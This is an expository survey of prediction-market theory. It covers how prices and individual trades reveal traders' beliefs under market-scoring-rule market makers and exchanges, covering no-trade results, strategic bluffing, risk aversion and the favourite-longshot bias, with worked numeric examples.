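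Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, prove the general result that risk-averse traders with rational expectations never trade after receiving private information, if they start from a position in which no exchange could make one of them better off without making another worse off. Milgrom and Stokey also argue that price changes can still reveal the information, and that there is always an equilibrium in which they reveal all of it.

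It is less clear how prices would come to reflect the information of people who don't trade. Milgrom and Stokey raise this question and answer that it needs a model of how prices form. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that rational expectations remove the need for such a model, because they amount to assuming that everybody can calculate the equilibrium price. The objection is fair for anyone who hopes to learn from trades, because there would be no trades to interpret if the theorem applied to a real exchange.

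People trade on exchanges, so at least one of the conditions must fail there. Some traders want insurance. Others, called noise traders, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to information, and informed traders can profit from them. Traders may also start from different probabilities, so they can see the same evidence and still disagree. Ottaviani and Sørensen have shown that the price may then underreact to news.

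A subsidized market maker avoids the problem because it sells at the price its formula gives, without drawing any conclusion from the fact that somebody wants to buy. Suppose an LMSR with b = 100 offers the two-heads contract at its initial probability of 0.25. Alice buys after heads until the price is 0.50 and expects to earn $14.38. If Bob trades honestly after her, the price ends at 1 or 0, and the operator loses an average of $56.23 to the two of them. (Strictly, an LMSR price can get as close to 0 or 1 as anyone likes but never reach it.)

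### Who would pay for information

Alice and Bob got their information free. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz considered information that costs money, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would earn back the cost of finding it out. People would stop paying for information, and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough to reward those who pay for research.

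A subsidy doesn't remove this limit, but it determines how close to the truth the price can get. Suppose traders arrive one at a time at an LMSR with b = 100, and each can pay for a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. The clue raises a trader's expected profit by $19.27 at a price of 0.50, by $12.65 at 0.80, and by $4.52 at 0.941, which is the price after two clues for "yes". If a clue costs $10, nobody buys one once the price reaches 0.941. A trader who arrives then and doesn't trade may have no private information.

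With b = 1,000, the clue is worth ten times as much at every price, and traders keep buying clues until the price reaches 0.996. But the operator's largest possible loss is also ten times as large.

Traders may collect too much or too little information before they submit their orders. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) identifies conditions under which each happens. It also shows that, in general, no policy based only on prices and individual trading volumes can make both the collection of information and the trading efficient.

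### When it pays to go first

A trader who expects to trade again may do better by hiding what they know. Chen and colleagues analyse a game in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Both are risk-neutral, and each knows how the other's information relates to their own.

The argument uses the fact that two successive trades in an LMSR pay the same in total as one trade from the first price to the last. Alice trades honestly on her final turn because she can no longer gain by deceiving anyone, and Bob trades honestly because he has only one turn. The last price therefore combines both people's information whatever Alice does first. Their total expected profit is fixed, so Alice maximizes her own by minimizing Bob's.

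When clues are conditionally independent, such as the customers' experiences with their products, Bob earns least if Alice reveals everything at once. Their clues partly duplicate each other, so whoever trades first gets paid for the overlap. In the example with 80% clues, the first trader expects $19.27 and the second $12.65. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is then the only equilibrium if every clue is informative and no two clues lead to the same belief. In an equilibrium, no trader can gain by changing only their own strategy. The result holds for any finite number of traders and turns. An observer can therefore interpret each purchase as if the traders were myopic.

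In the two-coin example, by contrast, each person's information is worth more once the other's is public, because the coins are independent but together determine the answer. If both people trade honestly once, the first expects to make $21.58 and the second $34.66, so a trader who could choose would wait for the other to trade first.

Chen and colleagues suggest that voters who bet on an election are in a similar position if each knows their own vote and the votes are independent. If such a trader does not trade early on, we learn little about whether they agree with the price.

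### Bluffing with two coins

Alice can do better by bluffing than by waiting. Suppose her coin lands tails, so she knows the two-heads contract is worthless. If she trades honestly, she sells until the price falls from 0.25 to 0 and earns $28.77. If she bluffs, she buys until the price is 0.50, as she would after heads, and loses $40.55 on that trade. If Bob believed the bluff and had seen heads himself, he would push the price up to 1. Alice could then sell as many worthless shares as she liked at almost $1 each, so honest trading cannot be an equilibrium.

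Chen and colleagues solve a version in which Alice's first trade must be either honest or the one she would make after heads. With fair coins, Alice bluffs a third of the time after tails. Bob knows this, so when he has seen heads and the price is 0.50, he raises it only to 0.75. Alice then sells until the price is 0, which earns her $138.63. A bluff loses her $40.55 on the first trade, and Bob has heads half the time, so she earns −$40.55 + ½ × $138.63 = $28.77 on average. She would earn the same by trading honestly, so she has no reason to change how often she bluffs.

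An observer who sees the price go to 0.50 and applies the simple rule will conclude that Alice expects the contract to pay 50 cents. But there is a one-in-four chance that she is bluffing and knows the contract is worthless. Someone who knew how often she bluffs would value it at 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5 cents.

The game ends with the right price because everybody knows which trade is the last. If traders can always trade again, Chen and colleagues prove that with independent information of this kind, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades. They propose shrinking the gains and losses on later trades to discourage bluffing. In the coin game, if the operator halved the payments on Alice's second trade, she would bluff after tails only one time in fifteen. They prove that this discounting makes the expected gap between the market price and the fully informed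 price shrink exponentially as trading continues.

Ghoneim and Williamson show that traders in an ordinary market scoring rule report honestly only if they trade in a fixed order, each trades once and influences others only through that trade, and none expects to lose by listening to others. They also design markets where traders report honestly without these conditions, but the operator's worst possible loss is larger.

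### When the price ends up right anyway

The price can eventually reflect all of the traders' information even if bluffing delays it. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, studies risk-neutral traders who take turns infinitely many times within a fixed period and may bluff or wait. He proves that for a large class of securities, called separable, the price in every equilibrium approaches the payoff that the traders would expect if they pooled all their information. This holds both in a subsidized market and in one with noise traders instead of a subsidy.

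A security is not separable if the traders could all be stuck at the same wrong value. More exactly, for some set of starting probabilities and some value v, every trader expects a payoff of v whatever private information they receive, even though the true payoff may differ from v.

Ostrovsky's example, which he takes from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, is equivalent to a contract that pays $1 if Alice's and Bob's coins match. Each trader sees only their own coin and thinks the chance of a match is 0.50, whether it shows heads or tails. At a price of 0.50 neither has any reason to trade, so the price stays there, even though both know that the contract is worth either $1 or nothing and that their two coins together determine which.

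The two-heads contract and a contract that pays $1 for each head are both separable, so Alice and Bob's information reaches the price of either one if they can keep trading. For the matching question, the operator could offer one contract on each of the four possible results and add the prices of the two contracts that pay when the coins match.

The proof considers an outsider who watches every trade and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's probabilities must eventually settle, because they stay between 0 and 1 and never drift in a predictable direction. Suppose they settled while the payoff was still uncertain. Separability would then guarantee that some trader could expect a profit from correcting the price, and that this profit would not shrink to zero as trading continued. A trader who kept passing it up would not be maximizing profit, so the uncertainty cannot last.

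The theorem describes the price that trading eventually approaches, so it doesn't help an observer interpret a single purchase in the middle of trading. It also requires all traders to start from the same probabilities and to understand each other's strategies. Ostrovsky leaves open whether an equilibrium must exist when the operator doesn't discount later payments, even if traders can choose only from a finite list of prices.

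Whether traders get stuck can depend on small details of what they know. If each coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, Alice puts the chance of a match at 0.60 after seeing heads and 0.40 after seeing tails, so her first honest trade reveals her coin. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, observe that a small change in private information can also destroy separability. They let traders buy extra information in every period and show that as its cost falls, the market comes to pool information for nearly all securities. With fair coins and b = 100, for example, Alice would pay up to $69.31 to look at Bob's coin, and her next trade would then move the matching contract to the right price.

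Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that a market may fail to pool information even about separable securities if traders have only vague probabilities and dislike that vagueness, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. They also show that the operator's choice of opening price then affects how much of the information the price reflects. They define a narrower class of strongly separable securities that avoids both problems.

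### Risk-averse traders who learn from each other

The traders in Ostrovsky's model care only about expected profit. Iyer, Johari and Moallemi (2014), in *Information Aggregation and Allocative Efficiency in Smooth Markets*, study strategic traders who are also risk-averse. They prove that the trading record eventually reveals all the relevant private information if the traders' holdings converge, their information is conditionally independent, and the prices per share of a tiny purchase and a tiny sale become equal in the long run. With a market maker that uses a smooth cost function, the last condition follows from the first.

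The information requirement rules out the matching coins, because seeing one coin doesn't help a trader predict whether they match, but seeing both shows whether they do. Iyer and colleagues can relax the requirement to allow for people who get information from one another, as when several investors rely on the same broker, but no one may draw on more than one original source.

The final price still doesn't equal the pooled belief, because risk-averse traders stop trading before the price reaches it. Iyer and colleagues describe this price as a risk-adjusted probability. If even one trader is risk-neutral, that trader keeps trading until the price equals the pooled belief.

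Otherwise an observer needs the final price and, for just one trader, the final holdings and the utility function. Dividing the price of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar to that trader if the outcome occurs, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the pooled belief. For exponential utility and a yes/no contract this becomes

ℓ(π) = ℓ(p) + aδ,

where p is the final price and δ is the number of "yes" shares the trader holds, including anything equivalent outside the market. Suppose the price settles at 0.70 and a trader with a = 0.01 holds 54 shares. The pooled belief is then 0.80. A trader in the same market with a = 0.02 should hold 27 shares. If that trader's holdings implied a different belief, at least one of the conditions must have failed, or the observer must have the wrong figure for somebody's risk aversion or outside stakes.

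This is the effective-belief formula again, but the π it recovers now combines what all the traders knew, rather than being one person's private opinion. The holdings alone cannot show who contributed which part.

The condition on small trades excludes markets that charge a fee per share. Iyer and colleagues note that it also excludes many financial markets, because a minimum price step keeps the buying price above the selling price.

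## Theory: the price on an exchange of traders who disagree

A market maker raises its price as a trader buys, and the price at which the trader stops buying indicates their belief. On an exchange, a small order may leave the price unchanged. A risk-neutral trader then has no reason to stop before their money runs out, so the order shows only whether their belief is above or below the price.

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, studies traders of this kind, who treat the price as fixed and have a limited budget. At a price of 0.50, someone with $30 buys 60 "yes" shares whether they believe the probability is 0.51, 0.80 or 0.99. If they believe it is 0.49, they buy 60 "no" shares.

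A larger order reveals more because it uses up the cheapest offers and moves on to more expensive ones. Suppose people are offering 50 shares at 55 cents, 100 at 70 cents, 80 at 78 cents and 200 at 84 cents. A risk-neutral trader with plenty of money who believes the probability is 0.80 buys the first 230 shares and leaves the rest. An observer can conclude that the trader's belief is between 0.78 and 0.84. If the same trader has only $30, they run out of money a few shares into the second offer, and the observer learns only that the belief is at least 0.70.

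Risk aversion makes a small order *more* informative. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, work out how much a trader with log utility buys at a fixed price. If w is the trader's wealth, π the belief and p the price, the trader buys

w(π − p) / [p(1 − p)]

shares, and a negative number means a sale. At a price of 0.50, a trader with $30 buys 36 shares if they believe 0.80 and 12 if they believe 0.60. An observer who knows the trader's wealth and knows that they have log utility can therefore work out the belief. Without knowing the wealth, the observer can't, because someone with $90 who believes 0.60 also buys 36 shares.

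### Stakes that grow with the disagreement

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) propose another way to size a bet. They consider a trader whose forecast is better than the market price but may still be wrong, and look for a rule that makes money on average whatever the true probabilities are.

Their rule starts from a proper scoring rule. Let π and p now stand for the lists of the trader's forecasts and the prices for all the outcomes, and let G(π) be the score that someone with belief π expects from reporting it honestly. The trader buys ∇G(π) − ∇G(p) shares, which is 2(π − p) shares of each contract under the quadratic score and ln π − ln p under the logarithmic score.

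With the logarithmic score multiplied by 100, a trader with a belief of 0.80 who faces a price of 0.50 buys 47.0 "yes" shares and sells 91.6 "no" shares. Selling a "no" share at 50 cents has the same result as buying a "yes" share at 50 cents, so the trade amounts to buying 138.6 "yes" shares. A risk-neutral trader with the same belief buys the same number from an LMSR with b = 100. Gu and colleagues prove that the two trades always match when the scoring rule corresponds to the market maker's cost function.

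The expected profit has three parts:

(forecast's expected score − price's expected score) + (distance between forecast and price) − (extra cost because the price moves).

The distance is a Bregman divergence, a class of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If 0.80 is the true probability, the first part is $19.27 and the second is $22.31. On an exchange where the price stays at 0.50, the trader expects to earn both parts, or $41.59. In the LMSR, the price rises as the trader buys, so the same purchase costs $22.31 more and the trader expects to earn only the first part, $19.27.

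A trader on an exchange can therefore profit without forecasting better than the price. Suppose the true probability is 0.60, so the price of 0.50 was a better forecast than the trader's 0.80. The trader still earns $13.86 on average on the exchange, but would lose $8.45 on average in the LMSR. A record of profits on an exchange shows that a trader tended to buy when the price was too low and sell when it was too high, but not that their forecasts were more accurate than the price.

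Gu and colleagues also prove that their rule is essentially the only one that guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecast scores better than the price. This result matters little for a single yes/no contract, because any bet on the right side has a positive expected profit. With three or more outcomes, however, reasonable rules can lose money on average. In one of their examples, the prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, a trader's forecast is 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The forecast is poor, but it has a better quadratic score than the prices. A trader who follows the Kelly rule loses 28 cents per dollar on average, while the rule based on the quadratic score makes an average profit.

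They tested the rules on 94,453 forecasts by AI models for events on Kalshi and Polymarket, assuming the bets would not have moved prices. With one of the prompts they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecast less accurately than the market, but betting on its forecasts under the quadratic rule would still have returned 16.8%. They also gave an AI agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days, and it finished with $360.67. A few trades produced most of this gain, and without the three best and three worst, the return falls from 80% to 24%.

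An observer who knew that a trader followed such a rule could infer the trader's belief from the size of the order, but only if they also knew which scoring rule the trader used and what the trader multiplied it by. For example, a purchase of 138.6 shares at 0.50 implies a belief of 0.80 under the logarithmic rule multiplied by 100, and 0.847 under the quadratic rule multiplied by 100. A trader who fits the three assumptions would not choose this trading rule, because it is meant to be reliable rather than to maximise expected profit.

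### What a posted quote reveals

Traders on an exchange can also post an offer and wait for someone to accept it. The price they post may differ from the payoff they expect. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents, and news will soon change its value to either 40 or 60 cents. If faster traders see the news first, they will buy from someone offering to sell at 55 cents only when the contract is worth 60. A cautious seller therefore asks for at least 60 cents, and a cautious buyer offers at most 40, though both expect a payoff of 50.

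Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, build a model on this caution and find a further problem when there are three or more outcomes. They assume that people who trade at the posted quotes always sell one outcome's contract and buy another's. This switch costs the asking price of the contract bought minus the bid for the contract sold, so its cost stays the same if every quote rises by the same amount.

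| Candidate | Bid and ask | Midpoint | Bid and ask, 3 cents higher | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Burke | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28, 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Cole | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18, 0.28 | 0.23 |

Switching from Burke to Ames costs 30 cents under either set of quotes. In both sets, the asks add up to more than $1 and the bids to less, so nobody can make a riskless profit by buying or selling all three contracts. Zang and colleagues prove that competition between the people posting quotes determines the cost of switching but not the overall level of the quotes. In an LMSR, by contrast, the displayed probabilities change only when somebody makes a bet that could lose money.

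The result depends heavily on the assumption about switches. A person who buys only the Ames contract pays 55 cents in one case and 58 in the other, and would notice the difference. An observer can also recover 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 from either set of midpoints by subtracting the same amount from each so that the three add up to $1. The problem does not arise with two outcomes, because each contract is the opposite of the other.

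Zang and colleagues find some sign of a loose level in Polymarket's records of 16,036 events with two to ten outcomes. Averaged over a market's life, the midpoints add up to $1 however many outcomes there are. But among markets of the same age, the total is 2 to 8 cents higher for each 2.7-fold increase in the number of outcomes.

### The price that balances the two sides

A single order reveals little about a trader's belief, but the price at which all the orders balance might reveal more. Manski was the first to work out what that price reveals in a prediction market.

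His model follows the Iowa Electronic Markets, where $1 buys a bundle of one "yes" share and one "no" share. There are therefore always equally many of each. At a price of p, people who believe the probability is higher than p put all their money into "yes", and each of their dollars buys 1/p shares. People who believe it is lower put all theirs into "no", at 1/(1 − p) shares per dollar. Let s be the fraction of all the money that the first group has. The numbers of shares are equal only if

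s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p),

which gives s = p. The price is therefore the share of the traders' money that belongs to people whose belief is above the price. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, it is also the share of the traders themselves. Only one price can satisfy this condition, since fewer people have beliefs above the price as it rises.

Manski credits the same equation to Mukhtar Ali's 1977 study of racetrack betting. At a track that takes no commission, a horse's implied probability of winning is its share of the total money bet.

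In late 2002, the betting exchange Tradesports sold a contract that would pay $1 if Saddam Hussein had lost power in Iraq by June 2003. At the start of October it cost 75 cents. Economists took this price as a market estimate of the probability of war. Under Manski's assumptions, it means that 75% of traders put the probability of Hussein losing power above 0.75. The median trader's belief is therefore above the price, but we can't tell from the price by how much. In general, most traders' beliefs are above the price when it is over 0.50 and below it when it is under 0.50.

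The price also sets limits on the mean belief. A fraction p of traders have beliefs between p and 1, and the rest have beliefs between 0 and p. The mean is lowest if the first group all believe p and the second group all believe 0, which gives p². It is highest if the first group all believe 1 and the second group all believe p, which gives p + (1 − p)p = 2p − p². For the Saddam contract, the limits are 0.5625 and 0.9375 (Manski prints the second as 0.935).

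The price is exactly halfway between the limits, which are 2p(1 − p) apart. At a price of 0.50, the mean belief could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, while at 0.95 it must be between 0.90 and 1.00. The price does not show how widely beliefs vary. It can be 0.75 when everyone's belief is close to 0.75, or when three quarters of traders are nearly certain of "yes" and the rest nearly certain of "no".

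If budgets and beliefs are related, these limits apply to the mean belief per dollar instead of per person. Suppose nine traders have $100 each and believe the event has a probability of 0.40, and a tenth has $2,100 and believes the probability is 0.80. The tenth has 70% of the money, so the price is 0.70. The mean belief per dollar is 0.68, within the limits of 0.49 and 0.91, but the mean belief per person is 0.44, below the lower limit.

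Manski also lets traders revise their beliefs after seeing the price. If each trader's belief moves part of the way towards the price, it stays on the same side. The same people therefore want the same shares, and the price doesn't change. The mean belief moves closer to the price, but an observer cannot tell from the price whether traders have revised their beliefs. In the LMSR, by contrast, a trader who moves towards the market price buys fewer shares.

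### What risk aversion does to the price

Manski's widest limits come from extreme cases in which every trader holds one of two beliefs. If beliefs are instead spread evenly between 0.40 and 1, with a mean of 0.70, the fraction of traders above a price p is (1 − p)/0.6. Setting this equal to p gives a price of 0.625, which is 7.5 cents below the mean.

*Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) shows that the gap disappears if traders have log utility. Each trader then trades w(π − p)/[p(1 − p)] shares. Purchases must equal sales, so if wealth is unrelated to belief, the average of π − p must be zero. The price therefore equals the mean belief, 0.70 in the example, however beliefs are distributed.

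Wolfers and Zitzewitz derive the same result and extend it to traders whose wealth and beliefs are related. The price is then the mean belief weighted by wealth. For the ten traders above, this price would be 0.68, compared with 0.70 if they were risk-neutral.

To compare other attitudes to risk, Gjerstad uses relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. It is 0 for a risk-neutral trader and 1 for a trader with log utility. The table shows how many "yes" shares traders with $100 each would buy at a price of 0.70, with negative numbers for sales. The last column shows the price at which purchases would equal sales if beliefs were spread evenly from 0.40 to 1.

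| Relative risk aversion | Belief 0.40 | Belief 0.60 | Belief 0.80 | Belief 1.00 | Total of the four | Price that balances the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −333.3 | −333.3 | 142.9 | 142.9 | −381.0 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | −257.1 | −99.6 | 82.3 | 142.9 | −131.6 | 0.673 |
| 1 | −142.9 | −47.6 | 47.6 | 142.9 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 2 | −69.0 | −23.0 | 25.4 | 142.9 | 76.2 | 0.723 |

At a price of 0.70, "no" shares cost only 30 cents, so a risk-neutral pessimist can afford more than twice as many shares as an optimist buying "yes". The pessimists therefore have more effect on the price and pull it below the mean belief. As risk aversion rises, traders with moderate beliefs stake less, but a trader who is certain still stakes everything. Above a relative risk aversion of 1, the most confident traders have the greatest effect and push the price above the mean belief.

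Gjerstad proves that when traders' beliefs are symmetric around their mean, the price lies between the mean belief and 0.50 if relative risk aversion is below 1, and further from 0.50 than the mean belief if it is above 1. For relative risk aversion between 0 and 0.5, he relies on calculations instead of a proof.

The first case could explain the favourite-longshot bias, in which cheap contracts pay off less often than their prices imply and expensive ones pay off more often. If traders' mean belief is accurate and they are only mildly risk-averse, a contract with a true probability of 0.70 sells for less than 70 cents. Earlier writers often explained the bias by assuming that bettors enjoy risk.

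The size of the gap depends on how much traders disagree. If beliefs range only from 0.65 to 0.75, even risk-neutral traders produce a price of 0.682, within two cents of the mean belief. When beliefs are spread over ten percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the gap is usually within a percentage point for risk-averse traders, and that Manski's risk-neutral traders always produce the largest gap. Gjerstad considers beliefs that range as widely as 0 to 1 but cluster in the middle. The price then stays within 0.8 cents of the mean belief if relative risk aversion is between 0.68 and 0.97, the range of one well-known estimate.

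These calculations show that the price on an exchange is often a good guide to the traders' mean belief. But it doesn't reveal what any one trader believes, as a purchase from the market maker could. Reading the price as the mean belief also requires assumptions about traders' wealth and attitudes to risk, which an observer can't check from the price alone.

### When the price equals the mean belief

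He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, prove that log utility is the only utility function under which the price equals the mean belief for every pattern of beliefs. They also replace Gjerstad's condition on relative risk aversion with one that covers other utility functions. It compares absolute risk aversion, A = −u″/u′, with a quantity called absolute prudence, P = −u‴/u″. For every symmetric pattern of beliefs, the price lies between the mean and 0.50 if P is greater than 2A at every level of wealth, and further from 0.50 than the mean if P is less than 2A. (They assume that only one price balances the market.)

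With relative risk aversion θ and wealth w, A is θ/w and P is (θ + 1)/w, so P is greater than 2A exactly when θ is less than 1. This confirms Gjerstad's pattern for the values his proof left out. With exponential utility, P equals A, so P is always less than 2A and the price is more extreme than the mean.

Under the effective-belief formula, a trader with exponential utility buys until the log-odds of the belief, minus aδ, equal the log-odds of the price. If all traders are equally risk-averse, purchases and sales cancel when the log-odds of the price equal the average log-odds of their beliefs. Log-odds grow very large near certainty, so confident traders affect the price more. For beliefs spread evenly from 0.40 to 1, the price is 0.754, while the average belief is 0.70.

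Differences in risk aversion can shift the price much further. In an example from He and Treich, two traders with exponential utility put the event's probability at 0.10 and 0.90, so their mean belief is 0.50. The price is 0.25 if the optimist is three times as risk-averse as the pessimist, and 0.75 if the pessimist is three times as risk-averse as the optimist.

Outside stakes affect the price even with log utility. Suppose each trader has $100 and will be $50 better off if the event happens. Traders want to hold contracts that pay if the event doesn't happen, so a mean belief of 0.70 produces a price of 0.61. If they stand to lose $50 instead, they buy the contract as insurance, and the price is 0.82. Stakes that are unrelated to beliefs and average out to zero across the traders don't affect the price.

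The conclusions about the direction of the gap also depend on beliefs being symmetric. In another of He and Treich's examples, relative risk aversion is 0.5, three quarters of traders put the probability at 0.10, and the rest put it at 0.90. The mean belief is 0.30 and the price is 0.272, whereas the rule for symmetric beliefs would put the price between 0.30 and 0.50.

With three or more outcomes, a contract's price can differ from the probability traders give that outcome, even when they all agree on that probability. Suppose two traders with the same exponential utility both give Ames a 0.40 chance of winning. One gives Burke 0.10 and Cole 0.50, and the other gives Burke 0.50 and Cole 0.10. The price of the Ames contract is 0.472, because the traders bet against each other on Burke and Cole, which lowers the prices of those contracts relative to Ames. If the exchange offered only an Ames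 contract and a contract on "anyone else", the Ames price would be 0.40.

### Whether a good forecast has to match the mean belief

Marginal Revolution's 2004 blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* objects that Manski refuted a claim nobody had made, that prices equal the mean belief. Supporters of prediction markets say that prices forecast events well, and Manski offers no evidence that another way of combining people's information forecasts better.

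The mean belief is not always the best forecast. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that it is a good forecast if each belief is the true probability plus a random error, since the errors then tend to cancel. But suppose three traders each have a separate clue that is right 80% of the time, and all three clues point to "yes". Each trader believes 0.80, so the price is 0.80 under any of the models above. Someone who knew all three clues would put the probability at 0.985.

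Weighting by wealth could also improve a forecast. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that traders with a record of good judgment tend to become richer, and so gain more influence over the price. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, adds that people with more money to invest have more reason to do research before they trade. In his model, traders are risk-neutral, start with different opinions and can pay for better information.

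In one of his calculations, opinions centre on 0.50 and the event will happen. Without research, the price is 0.50. When traders can do research, the price rises to 0.57 if each has a budget of 1 unit and to 0.87 if each has 5. If opinions centre on 0.10 instead, research raises the price only from 0.19 to 0.44, even with budgets of 5. The argument also weakens if richer traders start with worse opinions.

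The objection is a good answer to anyone who only wants a forecast, although showing that prices forecast well then requires evidence about outcomes, not theory. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what traders believe. For that purpose Manski recommends surveys, which can measure how much people disagree and can include people who don't trade. Surveys usually don't reward accuracy, but he notes that researchers could pay respondents according to a proper scoring rule.

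### Why the price underreacts to news

The models so far take beliefs as given or let them move towards the price without crossing it. In *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) model traders who start with different opinions but agree about what each piece of news means. These traders infer all the available news from the price and update by Bayes' rule. They still trade because their starting opinions differ, so the argument that informed people would refuse to bet does not apply.

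Suppose the news multiplies everyone's odds by L. A trader with a starting belief of q then has odds of Lq/(1 − q). If traders are risk-neutral and have limited money, the price still equals the fraction of money that belongs to people whose updated belief exceeds it. A person's updated belief exceeds p when their starting belief exceeds p/[(1 − p)L + p]. If starting beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this gives

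p = 1 − p/[(1 − p)L + p],

which simplifies to p/(1 − p) = √L. On the log-odds scale, the price moves only half as far as each trader's belief.

For example, news that multiplies the odds by four raises the belief of someone who started at 0.50 to 0.80, but the price rises only from 0.50 to 0.667. At the higher price, optimists can afford fewer "yes" shares, and pessimists can afford more "no" shares. To balance the market, some people who would have bet on "no" must switch to "yes". The trader who is now indifferent between the two started with a belief of 0.333, and the price equals that trader's updated belief.

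The next table compares this price with the updated belief of someone who started at 0.50, and with the price if traders have log utility and no limit on their bets.

| News multiplies the odds by | Updated belief of someone who started at 0.50 | Price with risk-neutral traders and limited money | Price with log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
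| 4 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.717 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.870 |

With log utility, the price is exactly the mean of the updated beliefs, but it still underreacts to news. Good news raises the contract's price, which leaves optimists worse off and pessimists better off, so optimists take smaller risks and pessimists take larger ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the price underreacts whenever traders' opinions differ and their absolute risk aversion falls as they grow richer. With exponential utility, wealth does not affect risk-taking, so if no trader reaches a limit, the price moves exactly as far on the log-odds scale as each trader's belief does.

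This is another possible explanation of the favourite-longshot bias. An outsider who started at 0.50 would infer a probability of 0.941 from a price of 0.80 in the risk-neutral market, and 0.059 from a price of 0.20. Unlike Ali's and Gjerstad's explanations, this one does not require the traders' median or mean belief to be accurate.

To infer how strong the news was from a change in price, an observer has to know how much traders initially disagreed. If the price rises from 0.50 to 0.667 and the starting beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the news multiplied the odds by four. If all the starting beliefs were very close to 0.50, the same price rise means the news only doubled the odds.

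For risk-neutral traders, the underreaction comes from limiting how much money each trader can invest, as the Iowa markets do. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that limiting the number of contracts instead would largely remove it. Suppose each trader can hold at most 100 shares and has enough money to buy them at any price. Half the traders must then hold "yes" and half "no", so the price always equals the median trader's belief. News that multiplies the odds by four would move the price all the way from 0.50 to 0.80.

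## Theory: many traders facing one automated market maker

On an exchange, the price depends only on the traders. With an automated market maker, it also depends on the opening price the operator set, and sometimes on the order in which people traded.

Ana and Ben trade in an LMSR with b = 100 that opens at 0.50. Ana believes the probability of "yes" is 0.80 and Ben believes it is 0.50. Neither learns from the price, and both can trade as often as they like. If they are risk-neutral and have enough money, Ana moves the price to 0.80, Ben moves it back to 0.50, and this repeats for as long as the market is open. Yu and colleagues note that the price may fail to converge for this reason when traders are risk-neutral. They also cite a result that the price in an LMSR converges to the traders' median belief if the traders are risk-neutral and have limited budgets.

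Risk aversion ends the cycle, because each share a trader holds makes the next one less attractive. The table shows what happens if both traders have exponential utility with a = 0.01 and Ana trades first. The last column gives the guaranteed sum that each trade is worth to the person making it.

| Trade | Trader | Shares bought | Price afterwards | Gain in certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
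| 1 | Ana | 69.3 | 0.667 | $10.54 |
| 2 | Ben | −34.7 | 0.586 | $2.90 |
| 3 | Ana | 17.3 | 0.627 | $0.70 |
| 4 | Ben | −8.7 | 0.607 | $0.18 |
| 5 | Ana | 4.3 | 0.617 | $0.04 |

The shrinking gains explain why the price settles. Hu and Storkey show that every trade lowers a single quantity for the whole market, which is the market maker's cost function plus the riskiness of each trader's holdings. It falls by exactly as much as the trader gains. In the example this quantity can fall by $14.38 at most, so the traders soon have almost nothing left to gain. (Abernethy and colleagues use the same quantity but write that trading maximises it. It is convex, and the resting point is its minimum.)

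### Where the price comes to rest

Trading stops when the price equals everyone's effective belief, which is their belief adjusted for the shares they hold. For trader i, with belief πᵢ, risk aversion aᵢ and δᵢ shares, this means ℓ(p) = ℓ(πᵢ) − aᵢδᵢ, or

δᵢ = [ℓ(πᵢ) − ℓ(p)] / aᵢ.

The market maker has sold all these shares, so the price has moved from its starting point p₀ by

ℓ(p) − ℓ(p₀) = (δ₁ + δ₂ + …) / b.

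Substituting the first equation into the second gives

ℓ(p) = [b ℓ(p₀) + ℓ(π₁)/a₁ + ℓ(π₂)/a₂ + …] / [b + 1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + …].

The resting price is therefore a weighted average of the starting price and the traders' beliefs on the log-odds scale. The starting price has weight b and each trader's belief has weight 1/a, so less risk-averse traders have more influence. Abernethy and colleagues derive this for their general family of markets with b = 1, and Yu and colleagues derive it for any number of outcomes.

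Ana, Ben and the starting price each have a weight of 100. The average log-odds are (1.386 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.462, which corresponds to a price of 0.614. On an exchange with no market maker, Ana and Ben would trade at 0.667. The starting price of 0.50 lowers the final price, even if the operator chose it only for convenience.

An observer who knows how risk-averse the traders are can remove the starting price from the average, which gives 0.667 again. To recover one trader's belief with the effective-belief formula, the observer also needs that trader's holdings, which are 92.4 shares for Ana.

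The order of trading doesn't affect the resting price as long as people keep coming back to trade, because with exponential utility the amount they paid for their shares doesn't affect what they do next. But if each person trades only once, the price ends at 0.586 when Ana goes first and at 0.667 when Ben does. Abernethy and colleagues describe the result of such single trades as a moving average in which each new trade reduces the influence of the older ones.

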